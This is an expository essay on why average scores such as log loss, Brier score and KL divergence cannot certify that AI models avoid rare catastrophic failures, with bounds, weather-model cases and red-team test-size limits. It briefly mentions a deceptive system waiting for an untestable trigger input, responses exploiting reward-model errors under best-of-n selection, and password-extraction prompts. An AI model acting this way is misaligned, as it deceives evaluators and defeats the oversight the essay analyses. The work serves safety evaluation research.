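# Average-case fit metrics and the tail behaviour of AI models

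## What it would mean to certify a model from its average score

Developers usually judge a predictive model by its average score on data kept out of training. The score may be log-likelihood, squared error, accuracy or, in safety testing, the share of responses that a classifier flags as harmful. These average-case fit metrics suit most uses of a model, because most of the value lies in ordinary cases. Safety is harder to assess this way, because the harm that matters may come from a few rare cases that barely change the average. Certifying a model against such failures from its average score would mean using that score, with any other stated evidence and assumptions, to support an upper bound on their probability or expected harm.

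*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment with FourCastNet, an AI model of the global atmosphere. The researchers trained several versions on weather records from 1979 to 2015. One version had the full record. For another, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data, about a quarter, at random and kept the strong storms. The three versions performed about equally well on standard measures of global weather, including root mean squared error. They also performed about equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms (plots in the *Supporting Information*, 2025).

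Category 5 storms separated them. The test years held 20, one of them an artefact of the weather reconstruction that served as the truth. The full and control versions forecast the deepening of these storms fairly well, if somewhat too weakly. In the version without strong storms, intensification slowed sharply near the 988-hectopascal mark, and no forecast reached the lowest observed pressures. For Hurricane Lee in 2023 it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm in place of a Category 5, with nothing in the output to warn a user. The average scores were accurate about ordinary weather. Cyclones simply carry little weight in them: they occupy about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, a figure that Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) cite in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*

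Better training data can fix this failure. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that was trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database and forecast intensity better than specialised regional models. Chalumeau and colleagues also found that FGN, a recent AI model, located storms better than the leading physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they compared. Yet averages still hide differences between models. Two other AI models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, had nearly equal global scores, but GenCast was clearly better around cyclones. Even there, GenCast underestimated the strongest winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did at short and intermediate range.

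### Scores, divergence and calibration

A probabilistic model outputs a predictive distribution: a probability for each possible outcome, in place of a single guess. Write F(z) for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and f(y) for the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the density) that the forecast gives to the outcome y. A scoring rule S(F, y) is a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what then happened. The evaluator averages it over n held-out cases:

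(1/n) Σ S(Fᵢ, yᵢ)

Lower scores are better here, although some classic papers, including Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), use the opposite sign.

The log score is −log f(y), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Held-out log-likelihood is the sum or mean of this score over the held-out data, with the sign reversed. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability p, the Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain and it rains, the log score is 0.22 nats and the Brier score is 0.04. If it stays dry, they are 1.61 nats and 0.64. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the log score has no upper limit and is infinite when an event that was given zero probability happens.

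For numerical outcomes meteorologists favour the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every threshold z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 when the outcome y is at or below the threshold z, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives even odds to winds of 20 and 30 metres per second. The penalty is 2.5 metres per second if the actual wind is 30, and 22.5 if it is 50.

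What makes these scores trustworthy is propriety. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution G:

E_G[S(G, Y)] ≤ E_G[S(F, Y)] for every F and G

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimises its expected score. Suppose the real chance of rain is 70%. The expected Brier score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.22 for one of 80%, so the true probability gets the better (lower) score. Absolute error, |p − y|, is improper because its expected value is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast above 50%, whether 51% or 99%, has the same expected accuracy of 70%. The log score, the Brier score and (for distributions with a finite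 mean) the CRPS are all strictly proper.

Subtracting the true distribution's own expected score leaves the part of the penalty that is the model's fault. For the log score this excess log loss equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from truth to model:

KL(G‖F) = E_G[log(g(Y)/f(Y))]

where g is the true probability or density. In the rain example, a forecast of 80% against a true 70% has an expected log score of 0.639 nats. Of this, 0.611 is uncertainty that no forecaster could remove, and the excess is 0.028. An evaluator sees only the total, and must estimate or bound the irreducible part by other means before calling a model nearly perfect. Propriety also guarantees less than one might hope about models that are merely good. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

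Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. For continuous outcomes, the usual check is the probability integral transform (PIT), u = F(y), which gives the outcome's position in the forecast distribution. If each forecast is the true distribution and is continuous, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. Out of 1,000 outcomes, about 50 should then land above the forecast's 95th percentile. If 120 did, high values would be occurring more often than the forecasts imply.

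A flat PIT histogram is necessary but far from sufficient for a forecaster to be ideal. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds in which a mean μ came from a standard normal distribution and the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and gave the true distribution. Another ignored μ and always gave a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is right only over the long run. Two more distorted their forecasts at random. All four histograms were essentially flat. The forecaster who ignored μ lacked sharpness, the concentration of the forecast. A proper score such as the log score detects this better than the histogram does, since the expected log scores of the first two forecasters differ by ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 nats per case. Agreement far out in the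 tail needs a separate check.

### What the models predict and how developers score them

A reward model scores an AI's outputs, and developers use it to train a language model or to choose among its answers. Its underlying prediction is which of two responses people would prefer. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use in *RewardBench 2*, a response with reward r₁ beats one with reward r₂ with probability

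exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Rewards of 2 and 1 thus give a 73% chance that people prefer the first response. Training minimises the log score of these forecasts, but benchmarks mostly report accuracy. On most of RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing earns 25%. The headline figure is an average over six domains. Accuracy counts a harmful response rated far above a good one as one error, the same as a wrong response rated slightly above it.

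World models, which include AI weather models, predict how an environment will evolve and are used for planning, simulation or forecasting. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists the usual metrics, including one-step prediction error, drift over longer simulated sequences and, for driving, trajectory error and collision rate. Averages of such metrics can mislead even about ordinary prediction. *Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) tested whether video models could pick the true continuation of a household clip from eleven candidates. One version of V-JEPA 2 succeeded 43.7% of the time. With its predictor switched off, it could only match candidates to what had just happened, yet it still scored 39.6%. The predictor contributed much more in the later V-JEPA 2.1, which scored 73.6% with it and 44.4% without it. Some of a high score may therefore reflect only the near future's resemblance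 to the recent past, which is lost when a sudden extreme occurs.

A risk predictor outputs the probability of a harmful event. Public forecasting platforms usually score probability forecasts with proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel cite Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the log score. In language-model safety, the predictor is often a classifier that assigns each response a probability of harm, and the headline number describes the language model under test, not the classifier. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) follows this practice with 700 held-out harmful prompts and reports the fraction of prompts whose harm probability exceeds 0.4. It also reports quantiles of the harm probability up to the 99th, which describe the worse prompts, though only about seven of the 700 lie above the 99th percentile.

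### Three meanings of "tail"

Statisticians usually use "tail" to mean extreme outcomes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) treat extreme events as observations in the tails of the underlying population, such as the strongest storms or the deepest recessions. For a language model, the outcome is a response, and the tail consists of harmful responses that the model very rarely gives to a particular prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this tail in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful queries. With one answer per query and the most likely next word chosen at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries. Over 10,000 random samples per query, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%.

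Rare inputs are a different problem, because a model can fail every time it receives one. The Alignment Research Center, in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, considers an AI engineering assistant that is safe on almost every project description. If the dangerous descriptions are rare enough, a red team (people who search for harmful inputs) may not find even one. Sampling thousands of responses to each ordinary prompt would not expose this failure. The rare responses that Angell and colleagues found would also be missed by a test that used many more prompts but tried each only once.

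Some model behaviours are rare in testing and become common only when something optimises against the model. Suppose that one response in 10,000 exploits an error in a reward model to get the highest reward. Such responses barely affect the average score in a random test. But if a developer draws 10,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, it will be an exploit about 63% of the time. According to research summarised in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), high accuracy on held-out preferences does not necessarily lead to good behaviour downstream, and ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitable blind spots without removing them. How often these failures occur depends on how hard the optimiser searches, so no single test frequency describes this kind of tail.

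### The claim and its premises

The certification claim can now be put exactly. From an average score of at most ε on n cases drawn from a test distribution P, an evaluator concludes that the probability of catastrophe under the deployment distribution Q is at most δ, or that the expected harm under Q is at most h. In symbols, the evidence is

(1/n) Σ S(M, zᵢ) ≤ ε, with each test case zᵢ drawn from P

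and the conclusion is one of

Pr_{x∼Q}[C(M(x)) = 1] ≤ δ  or  E_{x∼Q}[H(M(x))] ≤ h

Here M is the model, C is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophe, and H is the size of the harm. The probability includes any randomness in the model's output. Because the test cases are a random sample, the conclusion also needs a confidence level, such as 95%.

The probability of catastrophe uses the Alignment Research Center's definition of catastrophe, which is behaviour that must never occur. The destruction of all life on Earth would count, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, however bad, would not. An evaluator may define catastrophe differently, as long as they do so before the test. The centre concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a detector that reliably catches such behaviour without preventing models from being useful, so even the meaning of δ depends on an imperfect detector.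 How small δ must be depends on how many queries the model receives. Angell and colleagues note that at one harmful response per million queries, a service with a million queries a day should expect about one harmful response daily.

Getting from the evidence to the conclusion takes four premises.

1. *Sample to population.* The n cases must be independent draws from P, and the developer must not have used them to train or select the model. There must also be enough of them for the sample average to lie close to the average over P.

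2. *Average to tail.* A low average over P must force the error to be low in the tail of P as well. The Alignment Research Center gives a reason for doubt in the case of KL divergence, which is itself an average: an internal feature that tracks lethality might be highly informative about catastrophe and almost useless for describing typical behaviour.

3. *P to Q.* Deployment must not make dangerous cases much more common than they were in the test. Coverage, the largest factor by which any case becomes more likely, expresses this: if coverage is K, an event with probability δ under P has probability at most Kδ under Q. A deceptive system that waits for one particular input, which its testers cannot produce, makes K infinite. Milder shifts matter too. Malik and colleagues found that results can fall significantly when the language model in training comes from a different lineage than the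 reward model, even if that reward model tops the benchmark.

4. *Bounded severity.* A bound on expected harm needs a limit on how bad a failure can be, or at least on its average size. A failure with probability one in a million contributes 0.0001 units of expected harm if it costs 100 units, and 1,000 units if it costs a billion. If severity has a heavy enough tail, its mean is infinite, and no positive probability of failure, however small, keeps the expected harm below h.

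## How wrong the tail can be when the average score is nearly perfect

Suppose that an evaluator has unlimited test data, so that the average score equals the expected score, and also knows the excess log loss. The second assumption is generous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that evaluators generally cannot estimate the excess log loss unless the model was trained to imitate another model whose probabilities are available. If deployment also matches the test, the only doubtful step left is inferring tail behaviour from the average.

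### One misjudged event

Take an event with true probability p, to which the model gives probability q. When the event happens, the model's log score is −ln q and the true distribution's is −ln p, so the model loses an extra ln(p/q) nats. When it does not happen, the difference is ln((1−p)/(1−q)). This is slightly negative if the model underrates the event, because the model was more confident that nothing would happen. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

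excess = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))

If the model is right about everything else, this is its entire excess log loss.

Suppose the model rates the event at one in a billion when it actually happens once in 10,500 cases. Each occurrence adds about 11.5 nats of excess loss, but averaged over all cases that is only 0.0011 nats. Slightly lower loss on the uneventful cases offsets 0.0001 of this, leaving an excess of 0.0010. A model within 0.001 nat of the best possible score can therefore underestimate the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of about 95,000. At a million queries a day, the event would happen about 95 times a day, although the model's estimate implies one in almost three years.

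For small probabilities, multiplying p and q by the same factor multiplies the excess by that factor. An evaluator therefore has to judge the excess relative to the probability of interest. To rule out that an event rated at one in a billion really has a probability of one in 100 million, the evaluator would need to know that the excess was below 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

Chen and colleagues prove a more general form of this limit. Take all the outcomes that the model underrates by a factor of N or more. Their combined true probability is at most

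excess / ln(N/e)

for any N above e ≈ 2.72. With an excess of 0.001 nat, outcomes underrated at least tenfold make up at most one case in 1,300, and those underrated 95,000-fold at most one in 10,500. No better bound of this kind is possible without further assumptions, since some pairs of distributions reach it. The result is also a certificate, if a modest one. An excess of 0.001 nat does prove that an event the model rates at one in a billion happens no more than about once in 10,500 cases. That may be enough for a harm that society can tolerate once in 5,000 cases, and is far from enough for one that must never happen.

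The same small average loss can also come from a large error on rare inputs. If one input in 10,000 always leads to disaster, a model can put the chance of disaster on those inputs at one in 22,000, and the error adds only 0.001 nat to its average loss.

### Long outputs

Developers usually report a language model's log loss per token (a word or word fragment). The losses add up over a response, so an excess of 0.001 nat per token becomes 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. With an excess of 1 nat, a model can assign a probability of one in a billion to something that happens in one out of 17 responses.

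Averaging over tokens can also hide an error within a single output. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows this for perplexity, the exponential of the average log score per token. Its proof covers a broad class of transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, on the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If such a model can copy ever longer stretches of some string with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. When two long strings differ in a single bit, the model's predictions for them become almost identical. It therefore reproduces the familiar string in both cases, and averaging divides the penalty for the one wrong bit by the string's length.

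The researchers tested this on a small transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a string of zeros and a string of zeros ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer early. The proof establishes that such inputs exist, but not that users are likely to send them.

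Trained models need not be as bad as the worst case. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while the share of outcomes that the model badly underrated did not grow. They also proved that maximum-likelihood training can reduce this share faster than it reduces KL divergence if the model class contains the true distribution. But during training on the same kind of task, the share sometimes rose while KL divergence kept falling.

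In one safety experiment, a model's tail behaviour changed greatly while its average behaviour hardly moved. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave a small language model a secret password, told it never to reveal the password, and tested it with prompts designed to extract the password. They then fine-tuned the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, while changing it as little as possible. The KL divergence between the old and new versions was only 0.00046, but the highest leak probability on held-out prompts fell by an average of 2.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 400. This change was an improvement, but an equally large change for the worse could be just as hard to see in an average over ordinary prompts.

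### The Brier score on the same event

The Brier score is even less sensitive to rare events. Its expected excess is (p − q)², which is about 10⁻⁸ for the event above. Assigning the event zero probability would hardly increase this excess, but would make the excess log loss infinite.

The Brier score can favour the wrong forecaster when an event is rare. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a probability of one in 1,000 and two forecasters, one who says zero and one who says one in 400. Their excess Brier scores are 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.25 × 10⁻⁶, so the score favours the forecaster who rules the event out. That forecaster's excess log loss is infinite, while the other's is only 0.0006 nats. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) observes that, in general, the Brier score prefers a forecast of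 zero to any forecast above twice the true probability.

Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. The example doesn't justify going that far, because the true probability would still score better than both forecasters. Serafini and colleagues suggest matching the score to the task. They lean towards the log score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in an earthquake alarm system, but note that a few observations can have too much influence on likelihood-based comparisons.

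The difference between the scores comes from the decisions that they emphasise. Imagine users who each take precautions when the forecast probability exceeds some threshold c. A user whose precautions are cheap compared with the possible loss will have a low threshold. Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper score for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a set of weights w(c) on these thresholds. For a model that underrates the event, this gives

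excess = ∫ (p − c) w(c) dc, with c running from q to p

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those below one in 1,000 get only 0.1% of the total weight. The log score weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1−c)), which gives thresholds between one in a billion and one in 100 million almost the same weight as those between one in 1,000 and one in 100. But under both scores, the penalty at each threshold for missing an event of probability p includes the factor p − c. This factor can never exceed p, so the penalty at each threshold is smaller for rarer events.

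Developers sometimes give up even the log score's advantage, because infinite penalties are awkward in training. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes language-model forecasters trained with the Brier score and also considers a log score with a floor, which treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. The paper shows that this score is not proper. Suppose the true probability of an event is one in 10,000. A forecaster who reports that probability loses 6.9 nats if the event happens and a little if it does not. A forecaster who reports zero also loses 6.9 nats if the event happens, but loses nothing otherwise. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by assigning zero probability to every event rarer than one in 1,000.

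### Outcomes that only the model produces

A generative model can also fail by producing things that never occur in reality. Log-likelihood is a weak check on this, because it depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to real data. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, illustrate the problem with an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Start with an excellent image model that gives an image x the density m(x). Replace it with a mixture that uses this model 1% of the time and produces white noise, with density r(x), the other 99%:

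0.01 m(x) + 0.99 r(x)

The noise term cannot be negative, so the mixture gives every real image at least 0.01 m(x). Its log score is therefore worse than m's by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image. The scores of different models on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images can differ by thousands of nats, so a model whose samples are almost all noise could beat a competitor whose samples all look reasonable.

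More generally, mixing in a share λ of bad outputs raises the expected log loss by at most −ln(1−λ) nats, and by exactly that much if the bad outputs never occur in the real data. A model with an excess log loss of 0.001 nat could therefore produce one such output in every 1,000. The table gives the limits for several levels of excess log loss. The last row applies to a 1,000-token response with an excess of 0.001 nat per token.

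| Excess log loss (nats) | Highest true frequency of an event rated at one in a million | Highest true frequency of an event rated at one in a billion | Highest frequency of model outputs that never occur in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 84,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 17 | 63 in 100 |

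How much the noise matters depends on how people use the model. Theis and colleagues show that the mixture may still work very well for filling in missing parts of a real image or for classifying it, because a real image is so much more probable under the good component that the noise component barely affects the result. But someone who generates images from scratch gets noise 99% of the time. Inspecting samples would expose this fault at once, but it would miss the opposite fault in a lookup table of training images, which produces perfect-looking samples and gives new images very poor likelihoods.

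### Expected harm when severity has a limit

An evaluator who cares about expected harm can get a useful guarantee from a small excess log loss. Suppose that the harm H from any outcome lies between 0 and R. Pinsker's inequality states that if the excess is ε, the true distribution G and the model's distribution F never differ by more than √(ε/2) in the probability that they give to any event. It follows that

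|E_G[H] − E_F[H]| ≤ R √(ε/2)

At ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 2.2% of R. If the worst outcome costs $1 million, the expected cost calculated from the model is within about $22,400 of the true expected cost. This holds however the model's errors are arranged, including for an average over many inputs.

The bound is nearly as tight as possible for common events but very loose for rare ones. A model that assigns a probability of 50% to an event whose true probability is 52.2% has an excess of almost exactly 0.001 nat. With the same excess and a forecast of one in a billion, Pinsker's inequality alone would allow a true probability of 2.2%, over 200 times the limit from the direct calculation. To guarantee an error in expected harm below a millionth of R, an evaluator would have to show that the excess was below 2 × 10⁻¹² nats.

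Switching to another standard score would not make this much easier. Bao and Takatsu (2024) prove in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* that an excess score gives a meaningful bound on the error in the probabilities if and only if the score is strictly proper. They also prove that, for a broad class of such scores, the bound cannot shrink faster than the square root of the excess. Cutting the bound tenfold therefore takes about a hundredfold reduction in the excess.

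If severity has no upper limit, Pinsker's bound becomes infinite, and the real error can also grow without limit. Suppose the event that the model rates at one in a billion causes a billion units of harm each time it happens. The model predicts an expected harm of one unit, but the true figure is about 95,000. Doubling the harm per event doubles the gap between these figures and leaves the log loss unchanged. The same problem arises when statisticians approximate complicated distributions with simpler ones. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) gives examples in which the KL divergence is small while the error in the mean, or in the variance, is arbitrarily large. The paper measures KL from the approximation to the truth, the reverse of excess log loss, but swapping the two distributions gives the same conclusion here.

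A small KL divergence can also limit the error in expected harm when severity has no strict upper limit. *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations* (2018) shows that a small KL divergence implies a good estimate of the mean if neither distribution's variance is too large. Similarly, if the root-mean-square severity is at most s under both the true distribution and the model, Pinsker's inequality and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limit the error in expected harm to 2s(ε/2)^(1/4), or about 0.3s at ε = 0.001. But the condition on the true distribution is a claim about its tail, which a low average score cannot establish.

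Another bound needs a condition only on the model's own distribution. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) starts from a known duality between KL divergence and exponential averages, which implies that for any λ > 0

E_G[H] ≤ (1/λ) (KL(G‖F) + ln E_F[exp(λH)])

Suppose severity under the model follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so it has no maximum but large values quickly become rare. With an excess of 0.001 nat, the best λ bounds the true mean at about 1.045. But if severity has a power-law tail under the model, the exponential average is infinite for every λ, so the bound places no limit on the true mean. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found a similar difference when KL divergence limits how far training can move a language model from its starting point. The limit can work when errors in the reward have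 light tails, but with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being more useful than the original model.

### When deployment differs from the test

All of these bounds apply to the distribution on which the evaluator measured the score. Coverage carries them over to deployment: if it is K, then Q(x) ≤ K P(x) for every input x, where P is the test distribution and Q the deployment distribution. For any error e(x) that is never negative,

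E_Q[e(x)] = Σ Q(x) e(x) ≤ K Σ P(x) e(x) = K E_P[e(x)]

The average error can therefore grow at most K-fold, provided the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. This limit applies to excess log loss because its expected value for each input is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If K is 10, an excess of 0.001 nat in the test becomes at most 0.01 nat in deployment. An event that the model gives a probability of one in a billion could then happen once in 1,300 cases, compared with once in 10,500 before the shift.

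The error grows by the full factor K when the inputs the model fails on are K times as common in deployment as in the test. Suppose a model always fails on a type of input that makes up one test case in a million. This adds 0.000001 to its average error rate. If that type makes up one case in 100 in deployment, K is at least 10,000, and the failures add a full percentage point. Such shifts can happen by accident, and an optimiser searching for the model's errors can produce them systematically. If the type appears in deployment but never in the test, K is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error.

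A limit on the size of the error can sometimes compensate for infinite K. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, use a family of divergences that includes KL but can give more weight to large probability ratios. One case of their result requires only D, the average of Q(x)/P(x) over deployment inputs. If no error exceeds R, then

E_Q[e(x)] ≤ √(D · R · E_P[e(x)])

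With an average test error of 0.001, a maximum error of 1 and D = 10, the deployment error is at most 0.1. A coverage of K = 10 would guarantee at most 0.01, so the bound is ten times looser when only the average ratio is known. Mansour and colleagues also prove that their bounds are nearly tight, by constructing a deployment distribution that puts its extra weight on the model's mistakes. If the error is unbounded and K is infinite, the average-ratio bound also fails.

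A small KL divergence between test and deployment inputs cannot replace these conditions. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, however small the divergence, the highest risk scores under the two distributions can differ by an arbitrarily large amount once the deployment is large enough.

A better test score also doesn't always mean better performance after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes image classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels and a misleading clue, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. With few wrong labels, models that were more accurate on the original distribution were also more accurate on a shifted one where the clue was less reliable. With many wrong labels, this relationship reversed, but it stayed positive when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong labels. These results are consistent with the coverage bound,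 which limits how bad a model can become but doesn't guarantee that the better of two models will stay ahead.

Any argument from average scores to rare harms therefore depends mostly on bounded severity and finite coverage, and the evaluator must support both with evidence from outside the score. Strict propriety guarantees a correct tail only when the excess is exactly zero, which no real model achieves. If the excess is positive, however small, the model can underestimate the probability of a sufficiently rare event by any factor. The same limit applies to other proper scores.

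## What a clean test set shows about rare failures

The bounds so far assumed unlimited test data. Real tests are finite, and a safety test of a good model often finds no failures at all. Suppose that each of n independent trials fails with the same probability p. The chance that all of them pass is (1−p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, an evaluator finds the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

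(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate p comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Any higher p would have produced at least one failure in n test cases more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this bound, called the rule of three, to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen.

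AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.58% on its failure rate. This bound is useful, but it still allows about 5.8 million failures in a billion queries. Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries every day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

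The bound is weaker when an evaluator has seen some kinds of failure and wants one bound that covers all the unseen kinds. For M possible kinds, a simple correction replaces 3/n with ln(M/0.05)/n. With 50 kinds and 520 trials, each unseen kind could have a rate of up to 1.3%. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) start from this correction and tighten the bound using the observed counts. They also prove that if the number of kinds has no limit, an evaluator cannot set a useful bound before seeing the data.

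### How far a clean result can move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The evaluator compares two hypotheses: the model has an unacceptable harm rate p_u, or it has a lower, acceptable rate p_s. A clean result multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by the likelihood ratio

Λ₀ = [(1−p_u)/(1−p_s)]ⁿ

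A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the safer hypothesis. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. The evidential ceiling is the most a single result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a clean result, the ceiling is the value of Λ₀ at the largest n the budget allows.

To multiply the odds by τ or less, a clean test needs

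n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1−p_u)/(1−p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

The right τ depends on how bad each kind of error is. A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01. If p_s is half of p_u, as in most of Kaur's examples, reaching that τ takes 915 clean prompts when the harm rate p_u is 1%, but 92,097 when it is one in 10,000.

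The formula also gives the lowest harm rate that a given number of trials can test for. With 100,000 trials and a lenient standard of τ = 0.5, this rate is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. Below that rate, 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds.

The table shows the evidence from 520 prompts when the safer hypothesis has half the harm rate of the riskier one.

| Riskier harm rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Evidence from a clean result | Evidence from exactly one failure | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
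|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the safer rate | 2.77 bits for the safer rate | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.375 bits for the safer rate | 0.625 bits for the riskier rate | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.038 bits for the safer rate | 0.963 bits for the riskier rate | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.004 bits for the safer rate | 0.996 bits for the riskier rate | 460,514 |

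At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that the model is the riskier one by a factor of about 14. A single failure would also favour the safer model, though less strongly, so the comparison doesn't show that good news outweighs bad news. The riskier model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the safer one between two and three times, so one failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts.

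At a rate of 0.1%, the clean result provides only 0.375 bits of evidence and lowers the odds by 23%. One failure now raises them and is stronger evidence. As harm becomes rarer still, the evidence from a clean result approaches zero bits and the evidence from one failure approaches one bit, because a single failure is almost exactly twice as likely at double the rate. A reproduced failure also shows that the model can cause the harm. When the harm is rare, a clean result is almost no evidence about whether it can.

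The boundary depends partly on Kaur's choices. It would halve if the alternative were a model that never fails, and ten times as many trials would lower it tenfold. Automated testing can exceed 100,000 trials. Angell and colleagues drew over 3 million responses from each model, although we can learn little from these responses about queries outside their test set.

### Eight benchmark suites

Kaur compared eight safety suites of 250 to 2,100 items against these requirements. The audit uses assumed harm rates and distinguishes the suites only by size, so it shows what tests of these sizes could establish at best. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

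Most of the suites are large enough to detect common harms. A model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. At a rate of 0.1%, meeting the same standard takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A model with that rate would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

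Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. The suites in the audit had between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting that fall. At a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites were large enough to give an 80% chance.

Published results often omit the information needed for these calculations. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one binary harm measure with exact counts of both failures and trials. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Nearly all included a mention of uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer.

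### The older argument from life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced the same limit decades earlier. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not extravagant, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

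Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

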